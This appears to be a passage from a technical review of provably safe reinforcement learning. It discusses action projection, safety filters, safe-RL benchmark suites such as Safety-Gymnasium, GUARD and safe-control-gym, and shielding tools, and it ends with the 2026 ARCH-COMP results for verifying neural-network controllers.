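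Stolz and colleagues (2024) developed continuous masking further. Markgraf and colleagues describe the newer approach as sampling from within the safe action set, and class it with methods that need a set structured so that its centre or boundary points can be computed quickly. These masks address the main weakness of the earlier version. But Markgraf and colleagues test only projection, so their experiment leaves open whether better masks would outperform replacement.

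### Why projection can slow down learning

Markgraf and colleagues study the problem of different proposals leading to the same projected action, which they call action aliasing. For the car at 12 m, the proposals −2, 0 and +2 all become −2.85 and lead to the same next state and reward, so the data contain no sign that −2 was closer to being safe than +2.

The consequences depend on where the designer puts the projection. It can be part of the environment, as in the naive tuple, so that the agent proposes an action and sees only the result. Alternatively, it can be the last layer of the policy, so that the training algorithm differentiates through it. Markgraf and colleagues prove that both versions have the same best achievable return under mild assumptions. Training can still progress differently in the two versions.

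TD3 and similar algorithms train a critic network to estimate the return that follows an action. They train a policy network by shifting its actions in the direction that raises this estimate. If the projection is part of the environment, a perfect critic gives the actions +2 and −2 the same value, so its slope between them is zero and the policy gets no learning signal. A real critic's errors may leave enough slope for learning to continue.

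If the projection is part of the policy, the chain rule brings in the derivative of the projection itself:

$$\nabla_\theta \pi_{\text{safe}}(s) = \nabla_a \Phi(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \pi(s),$$

where $\Phi$ is the projection and $\theta$ now stands for the policy's parameters. Suppose the safe actions satisfy one linear limit, $n^\top a \le b$, where $n$ has length 1. An unsafe action then projects to

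$$\Phi(a) = a - (n^\top a - b)\,n , \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \nabla_a\Phi = I - nn^\top .$$

This matrix removes every component along $n$, which is the direction back towards the safe set. With two actions, the policy can still slide along the boundary, but it can't move in a corner where two limits meet. This loss follows from the geometry, so the quality of the critic doesn't affect it. Markgraf and colleagues cite Gros and colleagues (2020) and Walter and colleagues (2025) for this effect. Walter and colleagues focus on training by analytic gradients, where such derivatives are the learning signal.

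Markgraf and colleagues compared projection in the environment with projection in the policy, training each version seven times on the pendulum, the planar quadrotor, the navigation task and the energy management task. They used TD3 and A2C, an on-policy algorithm with random actions. They prove that both placements give identical updates for A2C, and the measured returns were the same. For TD3, projection in the environment did clearly better on every task except the pendulum, where projection in the policy had a slight advantage. On the harder tasks, several runs with projection in the policy failed to converge.

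They then tested remedies. For projection in the environment, they subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

$$h = w\,\lVert a - \Phi(s,a)\rVert^2 .$$

With $w=1$, the penalty for the car is about 23.5 for proposing +2 and about 8.1 for proposing 0. The agent can therefore learn that 0 is the better proposal, which it could not have learned from the constant penalty in Krasowski and colleagues' experiment. Markgraf and colleagues cite an earlier study in which proportional penalties often beat constant ones. Bejarano and colleagues (2025) confirmed this on physical quadrotors.

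For projection in the policy, a penalty in the reward cannot restore the missing part of the derivative. One remedy adds the squared distance to the policy's training loss, which moves the policy towards the safe set, but only as far as the boundary. Another, which the team proposes, trains an additional critic to predict all future penalties. Because this critic takes the original proposals as input, the policy can also learn to move into the interior of the safe set. The additional critic did better on tasks where safety and performance mostly agree, while the added loss did better on navigation, where the best actions lie at the boundary.

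TD3 with projection in the policy and the better remedy for each task matched or beat TD3 with projection in the environment and a penalty, but it took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. The published comparison shows each remedy at the best of four weights $w$, which favours the remedies over the unmodified versions but does not favour either placement of the projection.

Markgraf and colleagues did not test replacement, so their results don't settle where it ranks. They do limit how far projection's poor performance generalizes. Krasowski and colleagues tested projection in the environment with no penalty or a constant one, and the later results suggest that a proportional penalty could have narrowed the gap.

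The advice to use a penalty has exceptions, so a designer has to choose the penalty for the task. For A2C, the penalty clearly helped on the pendulum and quadrotor and helped slightly on energy management, but it slightly reduced the return on the navigation task, where an agent that avoids corrections may keep too far from the obstacles. On the pendulum, large penalty weights also made TD3 with projection in the environment much worse.

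### Whether a safety filter has to cost performance

Oh and colleagues approach the comparison from the other side and ask whether a correction limits the best return an agent can reach. They assume a perfect safety filter $\phi$, which meets two conditions in every state of the largest possible control-invariant set:

$$\phi(s,a)\in\mathbb{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)\ \text{ for every action } a, \qquad \phi(s,a)=a\ \text{ if } a \text{ is safe}.$$

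They prove that an agent trained behind such a filter can reach the same return as the best policy that never violates safety. The main argument uses the two conditions. A policy that is already safe passes through the filter unchanged, so filtering cannot lower the best safe return. Only safe actions reach the system, whatever the agent proposes, so the filtered agent always behaves like some safe policy and cannot beat the best one. An algorithm that converges in ordinary environments also converges here, because the filter turns one fixed environment into another.

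The theorem's conditions do not restrict which safe action replaces an unsafe one, so projection and failsafe replacement both qualify, provided that the safety function accepts every safe action. The paper does not draw the consequence for the ranking, which is that both methods would end with the same return, given enough training and an algorithm that finds the optimum. The differences that Krasowski and colleagues measured would then concern how fast the agents learn and whether they get stuck in a poor solution. Masking with concentric boxes does not meet the conditions, because it can permanently rule out the best safe action.

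The assumption of a perfect filter is strong. The barrier condition for the car rejects accelerations between −4 and −2.85, although all of them are safe. If the best policy needs one of them, training behind that filter cannot recover the lost return. Krasowski and colleagues also used a certificate that was only as large as their algorithm could make it. Because all their methods shared that certificate, they cannot determine from the theorem how much it reduced return.

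Oh and colleagues tested their claim with SAC on the Car Goal and Car Circle tasks, using five random seeds. Both of their filters replace an unsafe action with a learned fallback, so both count as failsafe replacement here. The experiment keeps the correction fixed and varies the check, the reverse of Krasowski and colleagues' design.

The simulation-based filter, which checks whether the car can still stop, had no violations. The neural filter had some, but fewer than unprotected SAC or a method that limits the expected cost. On Car Goal, the agents behind the two filters reached nearly the same return, and neither did worse than unprotected SAC. On Car Circle, the agent behind the simulation-based filter learned much faster and finished with a clearly higher return than the others. The task rewards driving fast near a wall, and the team suggests that the filter kept the agent from spending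 its training on crashes.

This supports the claim that filtering need not reduce performance, at least on two tasks with a car that can always stop. It is weaker evidence for the theorem, since neither filter is known to meet its assumption. The neural filter makes errors, and the simulation-based filter may reject an action that a better fallback could have recovered from. The Car Circle result also shows that changing only the check can change the return considerably, which supports Krasowski and colleagues' decision to hold the certificate fixed when comparing corrections.

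## Using general safe reinforcement learning suites that count costs

Oh and colleagues adapted their car tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, one of several public suites that researchers use to compare methods by reward and cost. Researchers could test provably safe methods on the same suites, so anyone who wants a new benchmark for these methods has to explain why the existing ones are not enough.

### What the suites offer

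OpenAI released *Safety Gym* in 2019 to measure progress towards agents that respect safety constraints while training. It has three robots (Point, Car and the four-legged Doggo) and three tasks (reaching a goal, pushing a box and pressing a button). In the accompanying paper, *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the field's standard formalism.

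*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended this suite with a race car, a four-legged robot called Ant, and running robots that must keep to a speed limit. It also added camera-only tasks, tasks with several agents, and a pair of robotic hands with restricted finger joints. In the navigation tasks, agents incur a cost when they enter hazard areas, touch pillars or knock over vases. The team tested 16 algorithms in 54 environments, with a cost limit of 25 per episode.

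*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) also builds on Safety Gym. It has eight ready-made robots, including a drone, two robot arms and a humanoid, and 72 predefined combinations of robot, task and constraint. Some of these include "ghosts", dangerous areas that move towards the robot. Zhao and colleagues set the target cost to zero and built every algorithm on the same underlying learner, TRPO, so that differences in the results come from the safety component.

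Zhao and colleagues describe a fourth suite, Gronauer's Bullet-Safety-Gym (2022), as having high-fidelity robots but only navigation tasks and four safe learning algorithms. They use this description to argue for their own competing suite.

The main argument for using these suites is their breadth. A team that reports results on dozens of environments can't choose only the task that suits its proof technique. The suites' robots are also harder to control than most of those in Krasowski and colleagues' survey, since a legged robot has many joints and constantly makes and breaks contact with the ground.

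Maintained baselines are another advantage, because the same algorithm can perform very differently in different code. Ji and colleagues compared three implementations of constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits each policy update so that the estimated cost stays acceptable. On a Car Goal task, the average cost was about 31, 41 or 62 depending on the implementation, and the reward ranged from 46% to 94% of an unconstrained agent's. A team that wrote its own CPO baseline could easily beat it without noticing that the implementation was weak.

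The suites also measure rewards and costs the same way for provably safe agents as for ordinary learners, so the two can be compared directly. A recorded violation by an agent claimed to be provably safe would reveal a mistake in the proof, its assumptions or its implementation.

### What a cost limit permits

The suites use the constrained Markov decision process introduced earlier, extended to several costs. The agent maximises the expected discounted reward $J^R(\pi)$ subject to $J_i^C(\pi)\le b_i$ for every $i$, where $J_i^C$ is the expected discounted sum of the $i$-th cost and $b_i$ is its limit. The published costs, however, must be undiscounted sums over an episode. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Ji and colleagues use, a cost of 1 at every step adds up to at most 100, but their tables contain costs above 900.

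A limit on average cost can favour a policy that breaks the rule in more episodes. Suppose each step in a hazard costs 1 and the limit is an average of 25 per episode. A policy that enters a hazard in 60 of 100 episodes and stays for 40 steps each time has an average cost of 24, which is within the limit. Another policy enters a hazard in only 3 of 100 episodes but gets stuck there for 900 steps each time, so its average cost is 27 and it exceeds the limit.

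The next table gives some of Ji and colleagues' results, with the average reward before the slash and the average cost after it. PPO is the unconstrained learner. PPO-Lagrangian subtracts a weighted cost from the reward, and the weight rises while the agent exceeds the cost limit.

| Task | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Goal | 32.6 / 58.9 | 14.6 / 9.8 | 26.2 / 40.7 |
| Point Goal | 26.3 / 48.2 | 12.5 / 37.6 | 20.5 / 27.4 |
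| Doggo Goal | 43.1 / 57.1 | 2.0 / 0.0 | 12.7 / 12.4 |
| Half Cheetah, speed limit | 7,014 / 933 | 3,025 / 0.0 | 2,738 / 5.7 |

PPO-Lagrangian met the cost limit on Car Goal even though its agent incurred an average cost of almost 10 per episode. On Doggo Goal its agent had zero cost but earned hardly any reward. Across the suite's Goal and Button tasks, every constrained agent with a recorded cost of zero earned less than 5% of the unconstrained agent's reward. On the speed-limit tasks, however, two agents had zero cost while earning 43% and 73% of the unconstrained agent's reward. Even so, zero cost in a limited number of test episodes does not prove that these agents can never exceed the speed limit.

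Setting the limit to zero would remove the difference in theory, because costs are never negative and their average can be zero only if the probability of a violation is zero. Zhao and colleagues set this target in GUARD and found that CPO, its relative PCPO and Lagrangian methods struggled to avoid violations altogether.

*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many benchmark studies compare only the final policy's return and cost, although an earlier proposal was to report the average cost over all of training as well. Comparing only final policies leaves out violations during training, which provably safe methods are also meant to prevent.

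### What a proof needs that the suites do not supply

A provably safe agent needs a conformant model, a safety certificate and a starting state from which it can stay safe. The suites that count costs were designed for agents that learn without a model, and they provide none of these in a form usable in a proof.

The physics simulator contains the equations of motion, and a researcher can run it forward from a given state. If the simulation is deterministic, a single run can check an action followed by an emergency stop, which is how Oh and colleagues' simulation-based filter works. But that check covers only the simulated robot. A conformant model of a real robot needs disturbance bounds, which the suites do not set. Ji and colleagues warn that results from their suite may not transfer to complex real-world applications.

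GUARD includes a method that shows what can happen without a certificate. Its Safety Layer projects the proposed action $a^{\text{ref}}$ to the nearest one that it predicts to be acceptable:

$$\min_a \tfrac12\lVert a-a^{\text{ref}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad g(s)^\top a + c \le d ,$$

where $c$ is the latest cost, $d$ is the limit and $g(s)$ is a learned estimate of how the action changes the cost. This looks like the projection in provably safe reinforcement learning, but the constraint comes from a fitted linear model and looks only one step ahead, which was not enough for the car approaching the wall.

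Zhao and colleagues found that the Safety Layer worked well for the drone and the three-joint arm but led to much higher costs on Ant, whose dynamics are strongly nonlinear. Before using the layer, they trained the agent without constraints for a third of the total time to collect data for the safety model, which a provably safe method could not do.

The safety argument works by induction, so it needs a safe starting state. In Safety-Gymnasium's Run task, the robot starts in a random direction at a set speed. If it starts too fast and too close to a boundary, no controller can prevent the violation, and the resulting cost doesn't measure how well the method works. Similarly, a robot may be able to escape one slow ghost forever but not eight that approach from different sides. Without a known set of safe starting states, it is impossible to tell whether any controller could have achieved zero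 cost.

### Observations and state variables

An agent's sensor readings can far outnumber the state variables that a proof has to cover, as in the energy management task. The table below compares the two for some of the suites' robots. The last column gives the number of state variables, counted from each robot's joints. A body that moves freely in space has six position coordinates, each hinge adds one, each ball joint adds three, and every coordinate also has a velocity. Point moves only in a plane, so it has three position coordinates.

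| Robot | Control inputs | Readings from the robot's own sensors | Positions and velocities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Safety-Gymnasium | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Car, Safety-Gymnasium | 2 | 24 | 22 |
| Ant, Safety-Gymnasium | 8 | 40 | 28 |
| Ant, GUARD | 8 | 36 | 28 |

The two versions of Ant have the same number of joints but different numbers of sensor readings. Safety-Gymnasium reports the sine and cosine of each joint angle, so eight angles become 16 numbers. GUARD reports each angle once but adds eight contact forces. A camera would add thousands of pixels without making the robot's motion more complex.

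A larger number of readings also may not include the information a proof needs. In Safety-Gymnasium, none of Ant's 40 readings gives its horizontal position. The agent learns about goals and obstacles from additional sensors, which probably explains why Oh and colleagues count more than 40 observation dimensions even for Car. A proof would also need a bound on those sensors' error.

A proof can sometimes leave out state variables. The angle of Car's wheels has no effect on whether it hits a pillar, and a conformant model can replace other details with a disturbance. But moving obstacles add variables. With eight fixed hazards, Point has six state variables, but eight moving ghosts would add at least 16 coordinates.

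The Point robot among fixed hazards would therefore be a realistic place to start. It has as many state variables as the planar quadrotor for which Krasowski and colleagues built a shared certificate. A suite could supply a model of this robot that includes disturbance bounds, along with a list of safe starting states, without changing the existing task. Ant would be a much bigger step, because it has 28 state variables, more than twice the 12 of a quadrotor flying in three dimensions.

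### ProSh and its guarantee on expected cost

Oh and colleagues obtained a hard guarantee by changing the task and simulating each action before the robot took it. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead kept Safety-Gymnasium's cost constraint and proved a weaker guarantee. Their method, ProSh, needs no model of the robot. It gives the agent a risk budget, which is the expected discounted cost the agent may still incur, and adds this budget to the state.

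A neural network called the backup critic estimates the lowest expected cost that can follow each action. The agent proposes one or two actions, with a probability and a share of the risk for each. The shield raises any share that is below the critic's estimate. If the average risk is then over budget, the shield mixes in a backup action, which another network chooses for its low estimated cost.

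For example, suppose that the budget is 10, the proposed action has an estimated cost of 16 and the backup action has one of 4. Leaving out discounting, the shield has to choose the backup action with probability

$$\lambda=\frac{16-10}{16-4}=0.5 ,$$

which brings the average down to 10. The agent still takes the riskier action half the time. A hard safety function would reject it every time if it could lead to a violation. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues intend this difference. In their own example, the best policy under a cost limit of 0.5 chooses equally between two actions, one of which ordinary shielding would block.

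Their main theorem bounds the expected discounted cost of the shielded policy by

$$x_0+\frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma_c},$$

where $x_0$ is the starting budget and $\gamma_c$ the discount factor for costs. $\Delta$ is the backup critic's largest error over all states and actions. The theorem assumes that the starting budget is large enough to cover the critic's estimate of the lowest achievable cost.

The experiments use $\gamma_c=0.995$, so the second term is $400\,\Delta$. With a budget of 10, an error of 0.025 doubles the bound to 20. An error of 0.475 raises it to 200, the discounted cost of breaking the rule at every step forever, so the bound no longer excludes any policy. An untrained critic could easily be this inaccurate, which makes the guarantee weakest at the start of training. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues cite convergence results for tabular learning, very large networks and growing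 datasets to argue that the error can become small. But these results do not give a value for $\Delta$ in the six tasks, and the reported measurements are rewards and costs.

Random exploration weakens the bound further. A second theorem treats noise as replacing the policy with an arbitrary one with probability $\xi$ at each step. If the highest cost per step is 1, this adds

$$\frac{\xi}{(1-\gamma_c)\,\big(1-(1-\xi)\gamma_c\big)} .$$

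At $\xi=0.01$ the extra term is about 134. The team suggests lowering the starting budget to compensate, but with a limit of 10 this works only if the noise affects fewer than about one action in 3,800. The tested version adds random noise to every action during training, so the theorem guarantees little at these settings.

The measured costs were much lower than these worst-case figures. The team trained ProSh on six tasks with three random seeds each and compared it with five other methods, including CPO, a similar method called FOCOPS, and PPO-Sauté, which, like ProSh, adds a safety budget to the state.

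| Task | Cost limit | ProSh's cost during training | ProSh's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 10 | Below the limit throughout | Higher than CPO, FOCOPS and PPO-Sauté |
| Hopper | 10 | Below the limit throughout | Similar to CPO and FOCOPS, lower than PPO-Sauté |
| Point Circle | 10 | Below the limit after a short initial period | Similar to CPO and FOCOPS, higher than PPO-Sauté |
| Car Circle | 10 | Below the limit after a short initial period | Very slightly lower than CPO and FOCOPS |
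| Point Goal | 5 | Below the limit on average, but not reliably | Lower than CPO and FOCOPS |
| Car Goal | 5 | Above the limit only if the standard deviation is added | Slightly lower than CPO and FOCOPS |

ProSh kept costs down during training better than most other methods, and on the two Goal tasks it earned far more reward than PPO-Sauté, the only method that stayed reliably below the cost limit there. However, the experiments used only three seeds, and the team chose ProSh's learning rates separately for each task. The paper describes the Half Cheetah result, a cost below 10, as "absolute safety". That is good performance on a constrained task, but it does not meet the definition of provably safe reinforcement learning.

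### Which suites are still in use

Successors have largely replaced the original Safety Gym. Ji and colleagues report that support for *mujoco-py*, the software link it depends on, ended after 2021, and SourcePulse's *safety-gym by openai* lists the repository as an archive. Safety-Gymnasium, which researchers still use in 2026, retains Safety Gym's robots and tasks.

Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, also criticise constrained methods for limiting only the expected cumulative cost. They train the agent with two estimates, one of how well it will do the task and one of how close it will come to breaking the rule. The safety estimate caps the task estimate, so a large future reward cannot make up for danger. In their experiments on Gymnasium and Safety-Gymnasium tasks, they also added disturbances chosen to work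 against the agent, which is closer to the conditions a safety proof has to cover.

Rao and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, the optimal policy stays safe at all times once learning has converged. Their experiments use neural networks and show almost no violations in testing. The guarantee does not cover training, so this method also falls short of provable safety in the sense used here. Researchers who want hard guarantees during training as well can use suites that publish their models.

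## Suites that supply a model, and competitions between verification tools

If a benchmark supplies only a simulator, two teams may write different equations for the same robot and so prove different things about it. This is the argument for publishing the dynamics, constraints and disturbances of every task. The Dynamic Systems Lab, a robotics group at the University of Toronto, similarly complains that Gym, the usual software interface for reinforcement learning tasks, has no analytical models or constraint specifications, and that this limits its appeal to researchers in safe control.

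### safe-control-gym

Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *safe-control-gym*, extended Gym with three systems: a quadrotor that moves only up and down (two state variables), a cart-pole (four) and a planar quadrotor (six). The agent has to hold a position or follow a path such as a circle. The planar quadrotor has two pairs of motors with thrusts $T_1$ and $T_2$, and it obeys

$$\ddot x = \frac{(T_1+T_2)\sin\theta}{m},\qquad \ddot z = \frac{(T_1+T_2)\cos\theta}{m}-g,\qquad \ddot\theta=\frac{(T_2-T_1)\,d}{I_{yy}} ,$$

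where $m$ is the mass, $I_{yy}$ the moment of inertia and $d$ the lever arm of the motors. The cosine is the loss of lift in a tilt, which Krasowski and colleagues' linearised version left out.

At every reset, the suite returns these equations in symbolic form, so a program can differentiate them, linearise them or evaluate them over a whole set of states. It does the same for the constraints, which have the form

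$$c^j(x_i,u_i)\le 0 \quad\text{at every step } i ,$$

where $x_i$ is the state and $u_i$ the input. Users can add linear, quadratic or simple upper and lower limits of their own. Suites that count costs only report a violation once it has happened, whereas here a method can read the rule as a formula before it acts.

The vertical quadrotor illustrates what such a model makes possible. Its equation is $\ddot z = T/m - g$. Suppose it has to stay below a ceiling at height $z_{\max}$ and can switch its motors off. Its strongest downward acceleration is then $g$, so a quadrotor climbing at speed $\dot z$ rises another $\dot z^2/2g$ before it stops. While it climbs,

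$$h = z_{\max}-z-\frac{\dot z^2}{2g}$$

is a safety certificate. At 3 m/s it has to leave 0.46 m of room. If a gust can push it upwards with an acceleration of up to $w$, the denominator becomes $2(g-w)$, and for $w=1$ m/s² the quadrotor needs 0.51 m.

This calculation requires a value for $w$. Yuan and colleagues' suite lets users randomise the starting state, masses and lengths; add noise, steps or impulses to the inputs and measurements; and apply outside forces such as wind. Only some of these disturbances are bounded. In one of their own tests, the team added normally distributed noise to the input. This noise is unbounded, so it rules out a hard guarantee. A benchmark for proofs would have to prescribe settings that keep the disturbances bounded. The suite makes that easy because it stores all of an experiment's settings in a configuration file that teams can share.

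The equations also differ from the simulation, which uses a separate physics engine to move the robot. Yuan and colleagues treat the symbolic model as prior knowledge that may be wrong. They do not bound the difference between the model and the simulation, so the model is not yet conformant. A team that wants a proof for the simulated robot still has to find a disturbance large enough to cover that difference.

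The suite's methods include classical and predictive controllers, the ordinary learners PPO and SAC, two learners trained against an adversary, a safety layer like the one in GUARD, and two filters, one using a control barrier function and the other predictive control. GP-MPC combines predictive control with a Gaussian process that learns the model's errors.

Yuan and colleagues gave GP-MPC a model whose parameters they had overestimated by 150%. PPO and SAC still needed about 1,000 seconds of simulated experience to match the performance GP-MPC had before any training. GP-MPC then reached its best performance with at most about a tenth of their data. The team attributes this largely to the prior model, which was reasonable despite its errors.

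The results for safety were similar. On the cart-pole, GP-MPC and a barrier filter that learned its model's errors reduced constraint violations with far less data than PPO with a safety layer. After training, all three violated the constraints for similar fractions of the time, and plain PPO did worse than GP-MPC and the barrier filter. But the comparison measures how quickly methods learn to avoid violations. A provably safe method should have no violations from the first step, so these results provide little evidence about which hard guarantee is best.

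The robustness ranking depended on the type of disturbance. A policy trained against adversarial input noise performed well under noise but less well with a pole of a different length. The model-based controllers appeared less sensitive to pole length than the ordinary learners, but they were no more robust to noise. A benchmark that tested only one of these disturbances would favour one group of methods.

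### Competitions and courses with real quadrotors

The same research group also used the suite for a competition at IROS 2022, a robotics conference. Entrants' controllers had to fly a palm-sized quadrotor through a series of gates to a target (Teetaert, Zhao and colleagues, 2024, *Advancing Reproducibility, Benchmarks, and Education with Remote Sim2real*). In the first of four simulated levels, the controller had perfect knowledge. The next levels added random masses and inertias, then random positions for gates and obstacles, and finally new random values in every episode. In a fifth stage, the organisers flew the entries on a real quadrotor in Toronto.

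The organisers counted an attempt as successful only if the quadrotor had no collisions and broke no constraints, and they ranked successful entries by flight time. This puts safety first, as a benchmark for provable safety should, but they judged safety only on the last episode of each level, and controllers could learn between episodes. An entry could have crashed in every earlier episode and still counted as successful.

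The controller from the University of Science and Technology of China did best on the two easier simulated levels, but on the real system it could not compute its commands in time and lagged a few seconds behind its simulated counterpart. The organisers had given hints about timing but had not enforced a limit. A time limit matters even more for provably safe methods, because a safety function that returns its result after the action has started offers no protection.

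Teetaert and colleagues reused the set-up for a course at the University of Toronto, where eight student teams planned paths around obstacles. The organisers randomly shifted each obstacle by up to 0.2 m in each horizontal direction. A planner can provably account for every possible shift by widening each obstacle by 0.2 m on each side.

The difference between simulation and reality is harder to include. When the organisers flew five teams' solutions five times each, the real path was on average about 9 cm from the simulated one, and the largest deviation in a flight averaged about 31 cm. The second figure gives a rough idea of the error that a model of this quadrotor would have to cover, but it is not a bound, because it is an average of maxima. The Technical University of Munich has run the challenge twice in a course since 2023.

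Researchers also use the suite to study safety filters. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Bejarano and colleagues tested their changes to training on the suite's simulated quadrotor and on a real one of the type used in the competition. A PPO controller trained without a filter tracked its path poorly once the team added one, because it had not learned how the filter would react. A controller trained with the filter flew more smoothly and accurately. This is a reason for a benchmark to keep the safety function active throughout training, even if its designers mainly care about the finished agent.

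### Spacecraft docking

Ravaioli, Cunningham and colleagues (2022) published *Safe Reinforcement Learning Benchmark Environments for Aerospace Control Systems*. One of the tasks is to steer an active spacecraft towards a passive one. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give the planar version's model in full. With $x$ and $y$ for the active craft's position relative to the passive one, it obeys

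$$\ddot x = 3n^2x+2n\dot y+\frac{u_1}{m},\qquad \ddot y=-2n\dot x+\frac{u_2}{m},$$

where $m$ is 12 kg and $n$, the rate at which the passive craft orbits, is 0.001027 radians per second. The safety specification is a speed limit that becomes stricter as the craft gets closer:

$$\sqrt{\dot x^2+\dot y^2}\;\le\;0.2+2n\sqrt{x^2+y^2} .$$

The craft may move at up to 0.41 m/s when it is 100 m away but only 0.2 m/s when it docks. This rule has the same purpose as the car's stopping distance in front of the wall.

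*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) describes planar and three-dimensional docking tasks in which a filter enforces this kind of speed limit. In both, the agent observes exactly the state variables used in the equations, four in the plane and six in three dimensions, which avoids Safety-Gymnasium's mismatch between sensor readings and state variables. None of the tools in the 2026 verification competition could solve the docking problem, although its linear dynamics, small state and published rule make it look easy to prove.

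### Computing a shield from a grid model

For tasks with finitely many states, a program can compute the safety function directly from the model. Pranger and Könighofer present two tools for this in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. TempestPy computes shields and attaches them to Gymnasium, the successor to Gym. Minigrid Safe supplies grid worlds with slippery tiles, actions that sometimes repeat, and other moving characters.

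The user provides a model, a safety property and a threshold $\delta$. Minigrid Safe writes the model automatically in PRISM, a language for describing systems with finitely many states and random transitions. TempestPy then computes the risk of every action in every state before training starts:

$$\text{risk}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\;p_{\min}(s') ,$$

where $p_{\min}(s')$ is the probability of an eventual violation if the agent behaves as safely as possible from $s'$ on. The shield accepts an action if its risk is at most $\delta$.

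Suppose an agent walks along a row of tiles and slips sideways with probability 0.1. Next to the lava, a slip is fatal, so the risk is at least 0.1. One row further away, a slip only moves the agent beside the lava. If the safest behaviour from there ends in lava 5% of the time, and the agent is safe when it does not slip, the risk is $0.1\times0.05=0.005$. A threshold of 0.01 permits this action and a threshold of 0.001 blocks it. Pranger and Könighofer used these two thresholds in their slippery-cliff experiment, where the choice determined how far the agent stayed from the lava.

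TempestPy offers two ways to connect the shield to the learning loop. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions. This is action masking, so the learning algorithm must accept a mask. A post-shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces a rejected one according to a user-defined rule, such as braking or taking the safe action with the highest estimated return. Post-shielding works with any learning algorithm, but the corrections may bias what the agent learns, as they did with the naive learning tuple.

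Neither form gives a hard guarantee in the cliff world, because both thresholds are above zero. If no action meets the threshold, the pre-shield allows the least risky ones. With $\delta=0$, the induction argument applies, so an agent that starts in a safe state never needs this fallback.

Pranger and Könighofer used a threshold of zero in a second world, where an opponent patrols the grid. They modelled this world as a game in which the opponent always makes the worst move for the agent, so the guarantee does not depend on predicting the opponent's behaviour. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the opponent, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid it and continued to earn a low reward.

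Minigrid Safe comes closest to a ready-made benchmark for hard guarantees because it generates the environment and a matching model from the same definition. For any other environment, the user has to write the PRISM model and a function that translates observations into the model's states. TempestPy also lists every state explicitly, which restricts it to small problems. Pranger and Könighofer plan to replace the explicit list with a more compact representation and to add automatic translations for robotics simulators.

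### The form of a verification problem

The workshop on Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems holds an annual "friendly competition", ARCH-COMP, in which researchers compare formal verification tools on shared problems. One of its categories, AINNCS, covers systems controlled by a neural network and was in its eighth year in 2026. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2024) added two problems in *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*, bringing the total to 12, and the category has used the same 12 since.

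Each problem includes the equations of the controlled system (the plant), a trained network, how often the network issues a command, a set of starting states, and a specification with a time limit. In the cruise-control problem, for example, the car in front starts 79 to 100 m ahead and suddenly slows down. The network sends a command to the car behind every 0.1 seconds. For the next 5 seconds, the gap must stay above 10 m plus the distance the car behind covers in 1.4 seconds. This minimum gap is about 52 m at the start.

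A tool has to check whether the system meets its specification from all starting states at once. It encloses every command that the network could give for the current set of states, uses the plant's equations to enclose every state the system could reach up to the next command, and repeats. If no state in these enclosures breaks the specification, the tool reports "verified". If it finds one trajectory that certainly breaks the specification, it reports "falsified". Otherwise it reports "unknown", often because the enclosure has become too large to prove safety, even though the system may well be safe.

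| Plant | State dimension | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 12 | Keep the sideways position and three angles within limits for 2 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | Reach a height of about 1 m and stay there, over 5 s |
| Cruise control | 6 | Keep a safe distance for 5 s |
| Attitude control of a rigid body | 6 | Avoid a set of states for 3 s |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | Stay inside a box for 20 s, or reach a goal within 5 s |
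| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | Reach a goal within 10 s |
| Double pendulum | 4 | Keep angles and angular velocities within limits for up to 1 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Obey the speed limit for 40 s |
| Navigation | 4 | Avoid an obstacle and be at the goal after 6 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | Be balanced at the centre between 8 and 10 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 3, plus the last instruction to the pilot | Avoid a near-collision for 10 s |
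| Single pendulum | 2 | Keep the angle within limits between 0.5 and 1 s |

### Results in 2026

Four tools took part in 2026: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. The next table shows their results on the four largest plants.

| Plant | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor (12) | Verified, 33 s | Verified, 3,466 s | No result | Unknown |
| Airplane (12) | Falsified, 7 s | Falsified, 6 s | No result | Falsified, 2 s |
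| Cruise control (6) | Verified, 3 s | Verified, 3 s | Verified, 0.1 s | Verified, 0.5 s |
| Attitude control (6) | Verified, 5 s | Verified, 3 s | Unclear, 0.9 s | Verified, 7 s |

Sasaki and colleagues list immrax's result for attitude control as falsified in their overview but describe it as verified in the text.

Falsifying a specification takes only one bad trajectory, so the airplane results are not evidence that these tools can prove safety in 12 dimensions. The only such evidence comes from the quadrotor, which CORA verified in about half a minute. CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting states into 1,024 smaller sets and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers shrank the range of each of the six starting positions and velocities to a hundredth of its original width, which left a trillionth of the original volume.

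CORA's proof is impressive, but the quadrotor problem is easier than its dimension suggests. Six of the 12 variables start at exactly zero, and the specification concerns only the quadrotor's height. The problem also has no wind or other disturbance. In the competition, only the unicycle has a continuous disturbance, and it is tiny, at most 0.0001 in the equation for acceleration.

Some of the smaller plants were harder. No tool verified the docking problem with its original starting states. CORA's enclosure grew out of control, which Sasaki and colleagues attribute to the nonlinear speed limit, the only specification of its kind in the competition. The starting states probably contribute too. The craft can start 99 m away at 0.396 m/s, where the limit is 0.403 m/s, so an enclosure that overestimates the speed by 0.01 m/s exceeds the limit. When the JuliaReach team halved the starting velocities,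 their tool verified the problem in 7 seconds.

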